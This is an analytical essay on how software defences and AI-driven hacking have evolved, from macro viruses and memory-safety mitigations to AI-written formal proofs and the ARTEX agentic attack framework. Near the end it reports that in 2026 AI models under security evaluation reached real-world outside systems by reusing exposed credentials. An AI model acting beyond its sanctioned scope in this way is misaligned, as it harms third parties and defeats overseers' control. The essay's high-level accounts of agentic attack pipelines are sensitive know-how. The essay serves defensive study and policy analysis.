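A macro is a small program inside a document, used for tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. In 1995 a virus called Concept began spreading through macros in Microsoft Word, and in 1999 a macro virus called Melissa emailed itself around the world. Microsoft later made Office ask before running macros, but criminals wrote documents that persuaded people to click "Enable Content".

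One of the most successful users of this trick was Emotet, a criminal network that often spread through Word documents containing macros. According to MalwareTech, Emotet stole victims' email and used it to send convincing messages to their contacts. Later versions looked for messages the victim had not yet answered and replied to them. Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers by the time authorities took it down in January 2021.

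In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Windows attaches a hidden label to downloaded files, and when Office finds the label, it no longer offers a simple button for running the macros. Microsoft started introducing the block that spring, paused it in July after customers complained, and resumed later that month.

The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macros in email attacks fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of this fall came before the block had reached most customers, so criminals apparently began switching methods as soon as they learned of Microsoft's plan. Over the same period, their use of shortcut files and of container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175 percent. Files extracted from some containers did not carry the hidden label. Microsoft closed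 some of these gaps, and by early 2023 criminals were also sending malicious files inside OneNote notebooks.

Criminals switched to other methods, but these were not as good. Almost every office worker knows how to open a Word document, whereas a victim who receives a disk image has to open it and then open a strange file inside it. Each extra step gives the victim another chance to stop and gives security software another thing to check. Mandiant found that malicious email started a shrinking share of intrusions between 2022 and 2025, which is consistent with a lasting gain, although better email filters probably contributed too. Proofpoint's figures count attacks, not victims, so they don't measure how much harm the block prevented.

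### Making memory errors expensive to exploit

One method Morris used in 1988 is still important. A program called fingerd, which provided information about a computer's users, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but did not check the request's length. Morris's worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote neighboring memory, including the address of the instruction the program was supposed to run next. The new address pointed into the worm's message, so the program ran the attacker's code.

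Memory errors like this are common in programs written in C and C++, which leave much of the checking to the programmer. From the late 1990s, developers introduced protections that leave the mistake in place but make it harder to exploit. One puts a secret value next to the stored address and stops the program if the value changes. Another marks the memory that holds incoming data so the processor won't run it as code. Microsoft introduced this protection for core Windows programs in the same 2004 update as the firewall. A third, address randomization, loads parts of a program at unpredictable places, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write.

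If an attacker has to guess among 256 possible memory addresses and each wrong guess crashes the program, a worm that would have spread from each victim to 20 other machines now spreads to about 0.08 on average (20 ÷ 256) and dies out. Instead of guessing, someone attacking a single valuable target may find another flaw that reveals the address, or build the attack from code already in the program. Researchers had publicly described versions of this code reuse by 1997, years before Windows stopped running data as code.

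Attackers therefore often need several flaws where one used to be enough, which makes exploits harder to write and easier to break. If each flaw has a 10 percent chance of being fixed in a given month, an exploit that depends on one flaw has a 90 percent chance of still working at the end of it, while an exploit that depends on three has a 73 percent chance.

Prices suggest that such exploits have become much harder to produce. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys exploits and resells them to governments, listed a price of up to $500,000 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. It offered $2 million by 2019, and in 2024 its competitor Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million. These are advertised prices, not records of sales, and they also depend on how much governments want the exploits, so the tenfold rise does not mean the work has become ten times harder.

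Premise 3 is less certain for a defense of this kind than for a firewall. These protections work largely by requiring weeks of rare and expensive human skill, which AI may supply cheaply. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits for less than $20,000, an early sign of this. A firewall that drops a connection is equally effective no matter how much the person or program trying to connect costs.

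### Memory-safe languages

A more thorough solution is to write software in a language that rules out most memory errors, such as Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many dangerous uses of memory, and the finished program checks for others as it runs. If fingerd had been written in Rust, a 536-byte request sent to its 512-byte buffer would at worst have stopped the program, and Morris's code would not have run.

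Google began to support Rust in Android, its phone operating system, in 2021. It used Rust mostly for new code, where it expected prevention to do the most good, and did not try to rewrite all the old code. The table combines figures from The Hacker News (2025) and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) with figures that Google published earlier.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
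|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Under 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% |

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell by more than three-quarters in five years, while Android kept growing. A rise in other flaws therefore can't fully explain the falling share.

Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android's security at Google, estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one potential flaw, or 0.2 per million lines, which Google's developers fixed before release. One flaw is a small basis for an estimate, but even if the true rate were five or six times as high and the count was low by chance, Rust would still have about 900 times fewer flaws per line. A larger problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The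 old flaws in OpenBSD often took years to find.

Rust does not rule out every memory error. Operating systems sometimes need to use memory in ways the compiler cannot check, so about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe". The one potential flaw was in this code. On most phones it would not have been exploitable, because Android's memory allocator puts forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, and the error would have caused a crash. Vander Stoep concludes that the older protections are still necessary, especially since C and C++ code will remain in use.

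Memory-safe languages leave other kinds of flaw untouched, so a phone can lose most of one kind and still have many ways in. Google's November 2026 Android updates fixed more than 200 flaws of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The worst could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything. That number does not contradict the earlier trend, because one month's patches can include flaws that accumulated over a long time, and better tools may have found more of them.

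Attackers who can no longer use memory errors are likely to look for logic bugs, where a program breaks its own implicit rules without corrupting memory. For example, a shop's website might let a customer order minus three laptops and pay them the difference. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Defenders and attackers can both use that result, so removing memory errors may shift attacks to flaws where neither side has a lasting advantage.

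### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification goes further than a safer language. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof. If the proof and the specification are right, no attacker, however intelligent, can make the program violate the specification.

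This is consistent with Cohen's proof that no program can recognize every virus. Cohen's result concerns a detector that must be right about any program, including one written to confuse it. A developer has to prove something about only one program, and can rewrite that program if the proof is too difficult.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. The kernel had nearly 9,000 lines of code. At the same rate, verifying Android's 5 million lines of Rust would take more than 10,000 person-years.

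Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs rely on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. It went roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic started with tests that developers already used for fuzzing, each of which covers one part of a library.
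2. It turned each test into a specification, requiring the compiled program to finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude tried to prove this, and sometimes found and fixed bugs that made it false.
4. A proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected the result.

The proofs cover every possible input of that size. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction of them. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads a common file format.

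Nobody could read 180 million lines of proof, but a proof checker can verify them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs well suited to language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People need to trust the checker and the specification, but not the model.

The guarantee is narrow, however. It covers 239 entry points, or ways of feeding data into the libraries, and not everything the libraries can do. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use. They assume a fixed amount of memory, and they do not cover problems that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other code as it starts, or when the hardware malfunctions. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so people still running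 the old one are not protected.

The property is also modest, since a login program that accepts every password without crashing would pass a no-crash test. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to describe the system. They cite an engineer at Anthropic who got 16 bug fixes from a few short prompts asking Claude to formalize some code. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such an exercise doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

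Later work has removed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first published proof to cover the whole run of a program on x86, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers. The program ran under Linux and included the standard library that most Linux software uses. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of much more than the absence of crashes. A team of AI agents at Google DeepMind verified code from the messaging app Signal, as compiled for the type of processor found in most phones. The proofs establish, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The agents did not have to change Signal's code.

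The Signal proofs contain about 6.5 million lines that a checker can verify. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe how the processor works and what "secure" means. An attacker with a more powerful AI cannot break a valid proof, but can look for a mistake in the 26,000 lines or for an attack those lines don't cover, such as tricking the user into handing over the phone. The defender is still much better off than if they had to find every flaw before the attacker did.

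Verification is also less dual-use than bug finding, because a finished proof gives an attacker almost nothing. Failed proof attempts may help attackers more, since Anthropic is publishing the specifications it could not prove, and some of those may point to undiscovered bugs.

### What the successes had in common

Vendors paid for the firewall, the macro block and Android's move to Rust, and delivered them as part of their products. Customers got the protection without having to assess a risk, hire an expert or decide to act, and had to make an effort only if they wanted to remove it. This avoids much of the problem in patching, where each owner weighs the disruption and ignores the harm to other people.

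The defenses also removed features that few people needed. Most home computers never have to accept a connection from a stranger, and most people never have to run a stranger's macro. Microsoft's pause in blocking macros in July 2022 shows how much harder it is to remove a feature that customers still use. Healey says that companies and policymakers had to push Microsoft into its earlier security changes. Google had a more immediate incentive to use Rust, because its developers became more productive. Vander Stoep reports that reviewers spend about 25 percent less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and that developers undo medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

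None of these defenses came before the attacks they stopped.

| Method of attack | Early large attack | Default defense | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms using open network connections | Morris, 1988 | Windows XP firewall, 2004 | 16 years |
| Macros in documents | Concept, 1995 | Block on macros from the internet, 2022 | 27 years |
| Memory errors | Morris, 1988 | Data no longer runs as code in core Windows programs, 2004 | 16 years |
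| Memory errors | Morris, 1988 | Rust for new Android code, 2021 | 33 years |

Defenders were often slow to use technology they already had. Microsoft shipped a firewall with Windows XP three years before turning it on by default, and programmers had memory-safe languages long before Rust. Vendors usually acted once the losses became large enough or the new method became practical enough.

This weakens the argument for racing. Defenders put their most durable defenses in place years late, and those defenses worked because they did not depend on getting a capability before the attackers. But the delay did harm. Microsoft might have prevented much of the damage from Blaster if it had switched on the firewall when it released Windows XP in 2001. The record therefore supports putting such defenses in place early, which is different from racing to build the most powerful AI.

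Formal verification fits this pattern less well. For decades it was too expensive for most software, and it took a very capable general-purpose model to change that. It is not yet the default. Someone who downloads one of the 123 libraries for an ordinary laptop gets Claude's bug fixes once the maintainers adopt them, but gets no guarantee about the program the laptop actually runs.

### Containing fast attacks without AI

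In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins disputes the claim that defenders need AI to stop attackers who use it. Worms spread at the speed of computers long before there were language models, and he thinks the best way to stop fast attacks is to leave them nowhere to go. His main example is ransomware, which usually spreads through an office in four steps:

1. The attacker takes over one employee's computer.
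2. The attacker searches its memory for the login details of an administrator who has connected to it, perhaps to fix a problem.
3. The attacker uses those details to enter other computers, and repeats the search there.
4. Once the attacker controls the accounts that run the network, they install ransomware everywhere.

Defenders can block the second step with a Windows feature that isolates login details from the rest of the operating system. They can make the third step harder by giving every computer a different administrator password and preventing employees' computers from connecting directly to each other. These defenses work even if nobody notices the attack, so the attacker's speed makes no difference.

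Speed matters a great deal if defenders wait for an alarm. According to figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Marcus Hutchins on his blog MalwareTech, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an organization needs 30 minutes to shut an intruder out, an average attacker will get that far first, even if an AI assesses the alarm instantly. Hutchins proposes that security software automatically disconnect a computer and lock its user's account when it detects an attempt to steal login details.

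Hutchins limits disconnection to alarms that ordinary work rarely sets off, so the false alarms described earlier should be less of a problem. Disconnection is also easy to reverse. If wrongly disconnecting an employee costs $100 in lost work, and ransomware would cost $1 million, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 10,000. The calculation would be very different for a machine that controls a power station.

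Hutchins makes a strong case that many organizations could stop fast attacks with tools they already have. But each organization generally has to set up these measures for itself, so they lack the main advantage of the Windows firewall. He acknowledges that executives often see the work as slow, expensive and disruptive. The organizations with the weakest security are probably the least likely to do it.

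Old systems are also hard to protect in this way. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of its network, but the scanner still has to exchange images with other machines, and the flaws in its software remain. Verifying one small kernel took 20 person-years, so nobody is going to rewrite all such software by hand. Anthropic argues that standard defenses are no longer enough, and that AI makes proof practical for existing software. OpenNET points out that Anthropic's method works on compiled programs, so nobody has to rewrite them in a special language first.

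A proof can only confirm that a program is sound, but somebody still has to repair a flawed one, and AI models have been unreliable at that. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws. They varied the instructions, and in some trials let the models check their work and try again. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models rarely succeeded. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

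Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and developers now have stronger models. Proofs could also sometimes catch such failures, because a proof can cover every input, including those the tests missed. An AI could therefore propose repairs to old software and keep only those it can prove correct. This would work best for memory errors, where the specification is simple. It would work less well for an old payroll or hospital system whose original developers have left, because nobody may know exactly what the program is supposed to do.

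## Defensive tools and knowledge that attackers took over

Most defensive tools are more useful to attackers than a finished proof is. For example, a program that looks for weaknesses in its owner's network can usually find them in a stranger's network too. Premise 4, that building protective AI helps defenders more than it arms attackers, therefore depends on whether defenders get more use out of the same work than attackers do.

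The premise can fail in three ways. Attackers can use the defenders' tool, or they can obtain what defenders have learned, such as an unpatched flaw. The defense can also cause the damage itself, because security software often has more power over a computer than the programs it protects.

### The dispute over SATAN

In early 1995 Dan Farmer, a security specialist at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, and the Dutch researcher Wietse Venema were about to release a free program, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). It probed the computers on a network, listed the security flaws it found and explained how to fix them. Farmer told Grimes (2005), in *Network security*, that people at the time hardly understood how break-ins worked, and that anyone serious about security had to try breaking into their own systems.

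A Defense Department security chief compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Silicon Graphics came under considerable pressure and fired Farmer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY & TELECOMMUNICATIONS*. Farmer argued that publication would force administrators to fix flaws they had been ignoring. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* quotes him as also expecting "serious damage to some people".

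SATAN probably gave skilled attackers very little. The Independent pointed out that all the flaws it looked for were already public, although few people knew where to find them. A March 1995 post preserved in *Summary* (1995) adds that a similar program, Internet Security Scanner, had been available for two years and that early copies of SATAN were already circulating among hackers. SATAN most helped the administrators and would-be intruders who lacked the knowledge or patience to collect the flaws themselves.

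Farmer and Venema released SATAN on April 5, 1995, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. Silicon Graphics, which had fired Farmer, issued an advisory, also dated April 5, that listed its patches for the flaws SATAN looked for. CIAC (1995), a US government incident-response team, circulated the advisory. Farmer had hoped customers would get this kind of help.

Computer owners did not respond as well. In December 1996 Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and judged that intruders could break into or disable more than 60 percent of them. SATAN had been free for twenty months by then, but evidently this had not pressured everyone into fixing known flaws. Nobody seems to have measured whether SATAN caused more break-ins, so the critics' forecast was never properly tested either.

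### Cobalt Strike and its stolen copies

Cobalt Strike, which the programmer Raphael Mudge released in 2012, imitates an intruder who is already inside a network. Companies hire red teams to attack them with it and see whether their defenders notice. Its makers vetted buyers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the license controls and passed them around. Microsoft and its partners linked these cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries.

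In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra (which now sells Cobalt Strike) and a healthcare security group obtained a US court order that let them cut off servers running cracked copies of the software. In June 2024 police in several countries gave internet providers a list of 690 addresses linked to criminal use, and the providers took down 593 of them within a week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

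That is a large effect, and it shows that defenders can sometimes take a tool back. But Fortra counted copies of its own product, not break-ins, and criminals had begun switching to similar tools, such as Sliver and Brute Ratel, by 2022, before the court order. If 800 of 1,000 criminal groups gave up Cobalt Strike and 700 of those switched to an equally good tool, Fortra could report an 80 percent fall even though break-ins fell by only 10 percent. Without figures for the other tools, we can't tell whether defenders made a lasting gain or criminals just switched tools.

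The campaign also relied on copyright law, since the criminals were using software they had not paid for. That argument is much weaker when the software's author gave it away.

### AI testing frameworks in autumn 2026

To break into a network, a language model needs other software to run tools for it, feed back the results and keep track of the goal. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes how these "agentic frameworks" work. An operator sets a goal, and the system splits it into steps, runs a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, often against many targets at once. This automation is useful to both security testers and attackers.

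The most widely abused framework is ARTEX, which a developer known as Autumn-27 published in July 2026. Users connect it to a language model of their choice (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks.

The effect on attacks took a little longer to appear. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to frameworks designed for testing defenses, which they combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven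 attacks*).

The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike made a similar point in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), but thought the skill barrier had fallen so far that "now you only need the intent". Both points can be true, because a tool that offers experienced hackers nothing new can still enable many other people to become hackers.

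Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, had anticipated in February why mediocre attacks would be enough. An attacker who pays almost nothing for each attempt can afford to fail nearly every time. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a success is worth $5,000, so the average attempt brings in $5. If each attempt takes $200 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses money. If an AI does it for $2, the attacker makes an average of $3 per attempt. Defenders can reverse this without stopping every attack. If better passwords and prompt patching cut the success rate to 1 in 5,000, the average attempt brings in $1 and the attacker loses money again.

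The published cases are consistent with this. CrowdStrike found that a China-based group using ARTEX targeted more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft described another group whose agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organizations. In several cases, the group gained powerful access less than three hours after first targeting an organization.

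Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on October 8, saying the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June 1 and November 24, and 90 percent of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved may have been counted twice. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported a much lower figure of 1,465 machines in early November, perhaps because it counted only those running at the time.

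The same thing happened with another framework, CyberStrikeAI. Its owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, withdrew it on November 30. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had already made more than 1,300 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub alone, and that independent copies remained available.

Even successfully removing the frameworks might not have achieved much, because much of the hacking ability comes from the models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that existing hacking agents improved sharply with the models released around November 2025. The success rate of one research prototype rose by a factor of 16 to 25. For premise 4, this means that a developer can help attackers without building a hacking tool, by making better general-purpose models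 that eventually become cheap and widely available.

### How large the autumn rise was

Japan has published some of the most useful figures, because companies there must report personal data breaches to a regulator. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts reports of breaches caused by unauthorized access. The daily averages in the table are calculated from its monthly totals.

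| 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's and nearly ten times April's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says people think many of the breaches involved AI, but the regulator's table does not list those separately.

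The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. When someone breaks into a contractor that handles a company's data, both the contractor and the company may report it. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one service provider that affected about 2,200 companies. If each had filed a report, that attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. Still, attacks on companies that hold other companies' data do seem to have risen. A private survey in the same article counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Such providers had suffered fewer than ten a month until the summer.

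American agencies have released less detail. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organizations worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify the perpetrators or say which American agencies they had targeted. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has responded to "numerous" incidents but has not said how many there were or how many of the attackers got in.

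The FBI's advice resembles Hutchins's. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants organizations to cancel stolen login details and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Neither measure requires a better AI than the attacker's.

### EternalBlue, the flaw the NSA kept

SATAN and ARTEX were public from the start, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to keep EternalBlue secret. The agency had written this exploit after discovering a serious flaw in the way Windows computers share files. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

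The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and also helps protect American systems, so it had reasons both to keep the flaw secret and to report it. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 |
| April 14 | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
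| May 12 | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry, a worm that installed ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Estimates put the worldwide cost at up to about $4 billion. Hutchins stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before doing harm. This was lucky, because the worm's authors could easily have left the check out.

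NotPetya did more damage, which the White House put at about $10 billion in total. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, which planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. It spread partly through EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords from memory with a method taken from Mimikatz, a program that the French researcher Benjamin Delpy had published in 2011 to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. Those passwords let it enter computers that had Microsoft's patch, so not all of the $10 billion can be blamed on the NSA's secrecy.

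Both attacks came after the patch, so slow patching was also part of the problem. But the NSA's silence left owners very little time to patch. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. About 26 percent would still be exposed after 59 days, and almost none after five years, apart from machines that nobody maintains.

EternalBlue also shows a gap in Rescorla's inequality. In the inequality, p is the chance that an attacker finds and uses a flaw that a researcher has kept quiet about. The studies used to estimate p count people who discover the same flaw independently, but leave out theft and victims who learn of the flaw from an attack on their own computers. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some NSA tools from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them,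 and suggested that the group might have copied them from an NSA attack. If the chance of independent discovery is 12.7 percent and the chance that the secret gets out some other way is 10 percent, the combined chance is about 21 percent.

The NSA failed to keep EternalBlue secret, and losing an AI that finds flaws would be worse. EternalBlue no longer works on a computer that has Microsoft's patch, but if attackers steal the files of a model that can find new flaws, no single patch will make the model useless. A company that builds such a model to protect people, and withholds it from the public, therefore has to keep the files safe for at least as long as the model remains better than what attackers already have.

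### When the security software is the problem

Internet Security Systems grew out of the scanner that had been public for two years before SATAN, and the company later sold firewalls and intrusion detection. In March 2004 it disclosed a flaw in several of these products. The products inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack, and a malicious message could take control of the program inspecting it.

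About a day later, the Witty worm began using this flaw to spread. Within 45 minutes, it infected about 12,000 computers, nearly all of the vulnerable ones. It then overwrote random parts of their hard disks while continuing to spread, until the computers crashed. Only computers running the company's products could be infected, and the victims were unusually careful people by the standards of 2004.

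Witty infected relatively few computers because the products it attacked were not very common. On July 19, 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, roughly 700 times as many as Witty infected, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows so that malware cannot easily hide from it or switch it off. The update made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory it should not have. An ordinary program with this error would have stopped on its own, but an error in the core of Windows stops the whole computer.

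CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the computers crashed whenever they restarted, so people had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That is more than the estimate for WannaCry, although the two estimates cover different kinds of loss and different victims.

The antivirus figures suggest that people are safer with security software than without it, and nobody knows how many break-ins CrowdStrike has prevented. But a defense that runs everywhere, with full control and instant updates, can fail everywhere at once. A protective AI with authority to shut out intruders would need the same kind of access and would be harder to test than a list of 20 items.

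Tests of AI have already gone wrong in this way. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, including some outsiders' computers, as Martin reported in September. The developers were testing what their models could do to computers. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### The case for building attack tools anyway

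Zhuo and colleagues accept that AI hacking agents are dangerous but think defenders should build them anyway. They expect criminals to have such agents whatever defenders do, since anyone who controls an open-weight model can remove its safeguards with a little retraining. They also think defenders need to know which flaws an attacker could really use, because a large company may have thousands of known flaws and time to fix only some of them. An agent that tries to exploit the flaws will show which ones those are.

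They want to confine these agents to audited cyber ranges, which are practice networks where someone checks what each agent does. Developers would then use the results to train other agents that can only defend.

The cases above support the first part of this argument unevenly. SATAN and ARTEX packaged techniques that were already known, and other people had published similar tools. If Farmer or Autumn-27 had stayed silent, attackers would probably have had something comparable before long. By contrast, apart from the group that may have copied EternalBlue, no attacker is known to have used the flaw during the five years the NSA kept it secret. So "attackers would have got it anyway" is a good argument about a tool that collects known methods but a much weaker one about a rare discovery, and a very capable AI could produce both.

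Confinement is also difficult. The NSA lost its exploits, and the summer's evaluations reached systems that their developers had not meant to involve. A university laboratory would probably do no better, though it would likely face less espionage than the NSA does.

Happe and colleagues are more worried about release. They expect autonomous hacking agents to favor attackers in the short term, even if cheaper testing eventually helps small organizations that could never afford a red team. They argue that earlier tools had limits that made misuse easier to manage. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, gave more people access to attacks, but the collection was fixed and a person chose each target. An AI agent can improvise, its effects are harder to predict, and it takes less skill to use.

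Some familiar safeguards do little to prevent this. Requiring a person to approve each step protects a careful tester from accidents, but a criminal using the same tool will approve the steps of an attack. In 2013, governments added software for breaking into computers to the export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on trade in weapons and dual-use goods. Researchers objected that the controls would make it harder to share flaws across borders, and the United States declined to implement the rules as written. Governments later narrowed the controls to allow ordinary security work.

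Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions review dangerous research before publication. For example, an AI that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would have to stay in an isolated laboratory. Defenders could then build the tool without giving it to everyone, which is compatible with what Zhuo and colleagues propose, but both proposals depend on nobody stealing it.

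### Whether publication changes attack rates

Some of the best evidence on publication is about security flaws rather than tools. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 clients of an American security company. They compared flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner and reached slightly more of the clients, but there were slightly fewer of them in total.

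With Jon Ramsey, they also studied companies that buy flaws from researchers, report them to the vendor and protect their own customers before the flaws become public. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), they found that flaws disclosed through these companies were less likely to be exploited, and that attacks using them were fewer and spread less widely. These results are encouraging for plans to give defenders a capability shortly before everyone else, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

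These studies leave most of premise 4 open. They compare different ways of disclosing a flaw, so they cannot show what would have happened if nobody had disclosed it. The flaws that researchers publish at once may also differ in kind from those they sell. Intrusion detection systems recognize an attack more easily once somebody has described it, so secret attacks before disclosure are probably missing from the data. The alerts also come from a period when turning a published flaw into a working exploit usually took a skilled person's time, which helped limit the number of attacks.

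The evidence is weaker still for tools. Breach reports in Japan rose steeply within three months of ARTEX's release, but capable models were becoming cheaper over the same period, and there is no similar country without ARTEX to compare Japan with. ARTEX's withdrawal on October 8 did not make the tool scarce, so it did not provide a natural experiment.

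## Project Glasswing, a test of giving defenders AI first

Project Glasswing allows a better comparison than ARTEX because Anthropic gave a powerful bug finder to some companies and withheld it from others. It is the most direct evidence so far on premise 2, that defenders who get AI earlier can put protection in place in time. But Anthropic chose the companies itself, so any comparison has to account for other differences between the two groups.

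### Fuzzing and DARPA's contests

Defenders automated part of the search for flaws decades ago. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that programs were crashing because a thunderstorm was adding random characters to the commands he sent over a telephone line. He started the practice now called fuzzing by having students send random input to common Unix programs. The input crashed or froze between a quarter and a third of them. In 2016 Google began fuzzing important open-source programs for free, and by 2025 its service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

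Fuzzers are fast, but they mostly find flaws that cause a crash, and only in the parts of a program that their inputs reach. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that more than five million automated tests had missed in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program.

DARPA wanted to automate repairs as well. In the final of its 2016 contest, seven computers attacked each other's programs and patched their own without human help. Installing a patch took a program offline for one round and lowered the score, so the winner, Mayhem, did not always install the patches it had written. Mayhem then played against teams of human hackers and came last.

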